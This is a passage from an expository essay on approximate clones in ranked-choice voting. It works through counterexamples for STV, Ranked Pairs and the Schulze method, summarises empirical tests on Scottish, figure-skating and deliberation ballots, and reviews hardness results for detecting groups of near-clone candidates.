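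Some pairs will look close whatever the voters think. A ballot ranking m candidates has m − 1 adjacent pairs out of m(m − 1)/2, so the average pair is adjacent on a share 2/m of the ballots. The average α is therefore (m − 2)/m, and a similar count gives an average β of (m − 2)/3. With four candidates, some pair must be adjacent on at least half the ballots. With ten, the average pair is adjacent on 20 percent of them.

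### Why full protection is impossible

Suppose we ask for the two conditions of independence of clones to hold for approximate clones as well, so that either member of the pair can withdraw safely. No rule that follows the majority when only two candidates stand can do this, however small α is. Delemazure's proof needs only three candidates. With 1,001 voters, the ballots are:

- 500 voters: a b c
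- 500 voters: c b a
- 1 voter: a c b

Candidates b and c are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so a and b are approximate clones with α = 1/1,001. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, b must win when a withdraws. But c beats b by 501 to 500.
- If b wins, c must win when b withdraws. But a beats c by 501 to 500.
- If c wins, b must win when c withdraws. But a beats b by 501 to 500.

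A larger electorate makes α as small as we like without changing the argument.

This is hardly a fault in the rules. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, so Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method elect a, as does STV. When a leaves, a majority prefers c to b. The example also shows that two candidates can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Candidate b is an exact clone of c and almost a clone of a, yet 1,000 of the 1,001 voters separate a from c. On a left-right line, b would be in the middle.

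### Asking that one of the two can leave

Delemazure therefore considers requiring only that at least one of the two candidates can withdraw safely, as b can in the election above. This weaker requirement rules out mutual spoiler effects like the one under plurality in the twelve-voter election.

The weaker demand still allows one near-clone to spoil the election for the other. In the earlier nine-voter STV election, m would have won if l had not run, and two of the voters rank another candidate between l and m. If m withdraws instead of l, r still wins, so the election satisfies the weaker demand.

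Even this much is too much to guarantee. With four or more candidates, STV, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method all violate the weaker demand for arbitrarily small values of α and β. For STV, Delemazure's example with 45 voters is:

- 10 voters: a b c d
- 10 voters: b a c d
- 10 voters: d a b c
- 11 voters: c d a b
- 2 voters: a d b c
- 2 voters: b d a c

Only the last four voters separate a from b. The counts go as follows:

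| Standing | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | a 12, b 12, c 11, d 10 | a 22, b 12, c 11 | a 33, b 12 |
| Without a | b 22, d 12, c 11 | d 23, b 22 | – |
| Without b | a 22, d 12, c 11 | d 23, a 22 | – |

Candidate a wins when everyone stands, but d wins if either a or b withdraws. The proof for exact clones relied on each outsider having the same pile however many clones were standing. Here d's pile grows from 10 to 12 when a or b leaves, because two of the four voters who separate a and b have d as their next choice. That puts d ahead of c, so c is eliminated and transfers from c's ballots make d the winner. If we replace each group of 10 with a million voters, and the group of 11 with a million and one, the same four voters still change the result. But this requires an almost perfectly balanced electorate, with c ahead of d by a single vote.

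Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method have no trouble with this election. Both elect a when a stands, and b when a does not.

They fail together on another of Delemazure's examples, shown here with 130 voters, of whom 13 separate a from b:

- 59 voters: d a b c
- 52 voters: c a b d
- 10 voters: b c a d
- 2 voters: a b d c
- 3 voters: c a d b
- 4 voters: d c a b

Candidate a beats b by 110, b beats c by 12, c beats a by 8, a beats d by 4, and d beats b by 2. Candidates c and d tie. Ranked Pairs accepts the first two victories, skips c's victory over a, and accepts the other two. The ranking is a, d, b, c, so a wins.

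If a withdraws, the remaining victories are b over c and d over b, so d wins. If b withdraws, the remaining victories are c over a and a over d, so c wins. Either withdrawal therefore gives the election to an outsider.

The Schulze method elects the same three winners. When all the candidates run, the strongest path from a to c goes through b and has strength 12, while the strongest path back has strength 8. The strongest path from a to d has strength 4, and the strongest path back has strength 2.

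Exact clones would have the same margin against each outsider. Here c beats a but loses to b, while d beats b but loses to a. Candidate a wins only because b's victory over c cancels c's victory over a, and b cannot win alone because d beats b.

The size of these differences depends on how many voters rank another candidate between a and b. A voter who ranks c between them adds one to the preferred candidate's margin over c and subtracts one from the other's. The two margins over c can therefore differ by at most twice the number of such voters. Here ten voters rank c between a and b, all with a and b in the same order, and the margins over c are 12 and −8. Three voters rank d between them, and the margins over d are 4 and −2.

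The earlier proof that clones are harmless under Ranked Pairs still works for approximate clones if, for each outsider, both candidates in the pair beat the outsider or both lose, and these two contests are next to each other in the list of victories, ignoring the contest between the pair. Both conditions hold if few enough voters rank an outsider between the pair and the other margins are far enough apart. But if a fifth of the voters do so, the pair's margins over an outsider can differ by up to two fifths of the electorate, so this guarantee won't cover many real pairs.

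### Small fields and small cycles

The weaker demand is easier to meet with only three candidates. If STV produces a single winner, at least one of two approximate clones can safely withdraw as long as no more than a third of voters rank the remaining candidate between them.

To see why, let the pair be a and b and the outsider c, and ignore ties. If STV eliminates a or b first, that candidate could have withdrawn without changing the winner. If it eliminates c first, fewer than a third of the voters rank c at the top. At most another third rank c between a and b, and everyone else ranks c last. Of the voters who rank c in the middle, at least half put the same candidate on top, say a. If b withdraws, the voters who prefer c to a are fewer than a third plus a sixth of the electorate, which is less than half. So a beats c, and the winner still comes from the pair.

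The limit of one third is exact. The following 65 voters, who follow the pattern of Delemazure's example, go just beyond it:

- 21 voters: c a b
- 12 voters: a c b
- 12 voters: b c a
- 10 voters: a b c
- 10 voters: b a c

Here 24 of the 65 voters, or 37 percent, rank c between a and b. STV eliminates c, who has 21 first places against 22 each for the other two, and a wins. If either a or b withdraws, c beats the one who remains by 33 to 32. We can bring the share of voters who separate a from b as close to one third as we like by using larger elections of the same form.

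Ties remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose one voter ranks a c b, three rank a b c, four rank b a c and seven rank c a b. Candidates a and b tie for last place with four first preferences each, so a wins if the tie-break eliminates b, and c wins if it eliminates a. The set of possible winners shrinks to a alone if b withdraws and to c alone if a withdraws, although only one of the fifteen voters ranks c between a and b.

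Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method do better with three candidates. When they produce a single winner, one of the pair can withdraw safely, whatever α is. If there is a Condorcet winner, at least one of the pair loses and can withdraw. Otherwise there is a cycle in which, if the pair is a and b, we can assume a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If c wins, b can withdraw, because c beats a. If a or b wins, a can withdraw, because b beats c.

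The same argument applies to elections with more candidates if the number of voters is odd and the smallest group that beats everyone outside it has at most three members. The odd number matters only because it prevents tied contests. Removing a candidate outside the group doesn't change the winner under either rule, and the three-candidate argument applies within the group. The result doesn't cover the 130-voter election because all four candidates are in the top cycle.

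According to the studies that Delemazure cites, most large elections have a Condorcet winner, and the rest generally have a top group of at most three candidates. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method should therefore nearly always meet the weaker demand in practice. However, the proof doesn't depend on a and b being close. It also holds for two candidates from opposite ends of the ballot, and Delemazure considers the three-candidate result closer to independence of losers than to a result about clones.

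Nobody knows whether any sensible rule meets even the weaker demand for four or more candidates and some α above zero. Goto answers a different question, about exact clones and rules that give points for places on the ballot. Suppose a fixed share of voters, neither zero nor one, prefers the original to its clone. With four or more candidates, the only such rule under which adding the clone never changes which of the original candidates win is the one that declares everyone tied.

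Delemazure suggests considering rules that use chance, and requiring only that a withdrawal change each candidate's probability of winning by a limited amount. One simple rule that does this is to elect the first choice on a ballot drawn at random. If x withdraws, an outsider gains only from ballots that rank x first and that outsider second, and all of these voters separate x from y. An outsider's chance therefore rises by at most α. With the 1,001 voters above, a's withdrawal raises c's chance from 500/1,001 to 501/1,001. But this rule will sometimes elect a candidate whom almost every other voter ranks last, and few electorates would accept that in order to limit the effect of withdrawals.

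### How common are approximate clones?

Many voters may rank other candidates between two that most people would call similar. *Discovering Consistent Subelections* (Janeczko, Lang and colleagues, 2024) looks for groups of candidates that many voters rank together. In a field experiment on the 2017 French presidential election, held in Grenoble, the pair most often ranked together was Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou, both of the far left, but only 46.7 percent of voters ranked them next to each other. The group of three most often ranked together was Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Benoît Hamon and Emmanuel Macron, at 26.6 percent. Among 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi, the top pair was egg and cucumber roll, the only two vegetarian options, at 38.5 percent.

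That last figure is nearly twice the average across all pairs, which is always 20 percent with ten candidates. In a small electorate, it could have arisen by chance. When Janeczko and colleagues generated random rankings of ten candidates by 50 voters, the closest pair was adjacent on about 17 ballots, or 34 percent.

Delemazure examined the Scottish and skating profiles mentioned earlier, along with a collection from small-group deliberations:

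| | Scottish local elections | Figure skating | Small-group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 1,070 | 48 | 2,581 |
| Voters per profile | 43 to 2,905 | 7 to 9 | 5 |
| Candidates per profile | 3 to 14 | 14 to 30 | 4 |
| Profiles with exact clones | None | 22 (46%) | 943 (36.5%) |

In the deliberation data, the candidates were statements about topics such as climate change. A language model wrote them to summarize the opinions of a group's five members, who then ranked them. Many statements were alike because they drew on the same opinions. Random rankings of four candidates by five voters produce exact clones 17.3 percent of the time, so chance accounts for perhaps half of the clones in this data.

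In the Scottish elections, an average of 24 percent of voters separated the closest pair of candidates, with an average of 0.44 other candidates between the two. Most of these pairs came from the same party. For the closest pairs from different parties, the averages rose to 45 percent and 0.9. Of the pairs that at most a fifth of voters separated, 99.4 percent came from the same party. Party affiliation is therefore a good guide to which candidates are approximate clones.

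Approximate clones this close may be less common in elections for a single seat, where parties have less reason to put up several candidates.

### How often does a withdrawal change the result?

For each pair, Delemazure struck each of the two candidates off the ballots in turn and checked whether the winner changed in a way that independence forbids. The test applied single-winner rules to all three collections, including the Scottish ballots. In the next table, "approximate clones" are pairs that more than none but at most a fifth of the voters separate, and the figures are the percentages of pairs that passed:

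| Data and rule | Exact clones | Approximate clones, either can leave | Approximate clones, at least one can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, STV | – | 94 | 100 |
| Scotland, Ranked Pairs | – | 94 | 100 |
| Scotland, Borda | – | 84 | 92 |
| Scotland, plurality | – | 84 | 87 |
| Deliberation, STV | 100 | 85 | 96 |
| Deliberation, Ranked Pairs | 100 | 83 | 96 |
| Deliberation, Borda | 91 | 71 | 93 |
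| Deliberation, plurality | 91 | 73 | 92 |

These figures must be success rates, although Delemazure's caption describes them as failures, because STV and Ranked Pairs score 100 percent on exact clones, where they cannot fail. In the skating data, all four rules scored 100 percent in every column, because most competitions had a clear winner.

The most telling column for Scotland is the last, which gives the share of closest pairs in which neither candidate could withdraw without changing the result. That share was 13 percent under plurality and rounds to zero under STV and Ranked Pairs. So although elections like the counterexamples with 45 and 130 voters are possible, they hardly ever occurred among these ballots.

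The middle column is stricter, because if the winner withdraws, the other member of the pair has to win. This is often unreasonable to expect of pairs chosen without regard to closeness. Suppose a four-candidate election has no spoilers and the runner-up always takes over when the winner leaves. The winner and the runner-up pass as a pair, and so do the three pairs without the winner, but the winner's pairings with the other two losers fail. Four of the six pairs therefore pass, or 67 percent, compared with the 62 percent that STV and Ranked Pairs both scored on all pairs in the deliberation data. With 22 skaters, the same reasoning gives 91 percent, and both rules scored 92. Closeness makes a clear difference. In Scotland, STV rose from 76 percent for all pairs to 94 percent for approximate clones.

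The weaker test responds to closeness differently. In the deliberation data, STV failed it for 5 percent of the pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3 percent of the pairs that all five separated. When everyone separates two statements, one is often near the top of every ranking and the other near the bottom, and the unpopular one can be removed without changing the result. Delemazure concludes that the weaker test may be too weak to mean much, even though no known rule always passes it.

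STV and Ranked Pairs have few spoilers of any kind, which explains some of their advantage with approximate clones. In 93 percent of the Scottish profiles, the STV winner would have stayed the same whichever single loser withdrew. The figure was 98 percent for Ranked Pairs, 84 percent for Borda and 68 percent for plurality.

This evidence has two gaps. Delemazure left the Schulze method out of the test, expecting it to behave much like Ranked Pairs. That is plausible, since the two rules usually agree, but it remains untested. Delemazure also kept only the complete rankings, although the Scottish voters could rank as few candidates as they liked. This reduced the largest electorate from 14,217 voters to at most 2,905. The discarded ballots include those of voters who ranked one of a party's candidates and stopped, which can split the vote even under STV. The 94 percent may therefore be too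 favourable to STV as people use it.

Researchers can also test rules on real ballots by adding clones instead of removing candidates. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) inserts a clone just above or just below an existing candidate on every ballot that ranks that candidate. Under bloc voting, where each voter supports as many candidates as there are seats, it finds five elections in which cloning a loser would have won seats for both the loser and the clone. The clone ranked just above the original on almost half of the ballots. A supporter who votes for both gives the clone a vote that would otherwise have gone to another candidate.

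### Finding groups of approximate clones

Finding a close pair is simple. Ten candidates form only 45 pairs, and one pass through the ballots gives α and β for each. Larger groups are harder to find because there are so many of them. Forty candidates form more than 3.8 million groups of six.

To find a group that as many voters as possible rank together, we only need to check groups that appear as an unbroken stretch on at least one ballot. With forty candidates, each ballot has only 35 stretches of six, so a thousand voters give at most 35,000 groups to check. Janeczko and colleagues report that their algorithm takes a few seconds for elections with a few hundred voters and a few hundred candidates.

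The shortcut fails if we want a group that every voter ranks almost together, with at most q outsiders mixed in on any ballot, because such a group may not form an unbroken stretch on any ballot. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether there is such a group of a given size is NP-complete.

It remains manageable when q is small. Their algorithm works as follows:

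1. Pick any ballot and guess which members of the group rank highest and lowest on it. Everyone from one to the other is a possible member, and at most q of them are outsiders.
2. Look for a ballot on which the possible members are too spread out. At least one of the two at the ends must be an outsider, so try removing each in turn.
3. Repeat until no ballot is too spread out or too few candidates remain.

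There are at most q outsiders to remove and two options each time, so each guess in step 1 leads to at most 2^q branches. That is 8 for three outsiders but more than a million for twenty.

Dividing the whole field into groups is harder still, though it is easy with exact clones. With imperfect clones, it is also easy if groups have at most two candidates, because we can link every two candidates who are close enough and use a standard method to choose as many links as possible with no candidate in more than one. For groups of up to three, Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, even with only 14 voters and when two voters are enough to recognize a group. If the same voters must recognize every group, the problem is already hard for groups of at most two.

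With approval ballots, exact clones are candidates with exactly the same supporters, which is easy to check. But Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, show that dividing the candidates into groups of near-clones becomes NP-complete as soon as two members of a group may differ by a single supporter. They also warn that two unpopular candidates can look like clones just because hardly anyone approves of either, even if no voter approves of both.

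These results matter for any attempt to extend composition consistency by sorting approximate clones into groups before the count. Besides the computation, such a rule would need a cutoff for how similar candidates must be to form a group, and Tideman's objection to "ragged edges" would apply to that cutoff too. If candidates form a group when at most 20 percent of voters separate them, one ballot can decide whether the rule groups them.
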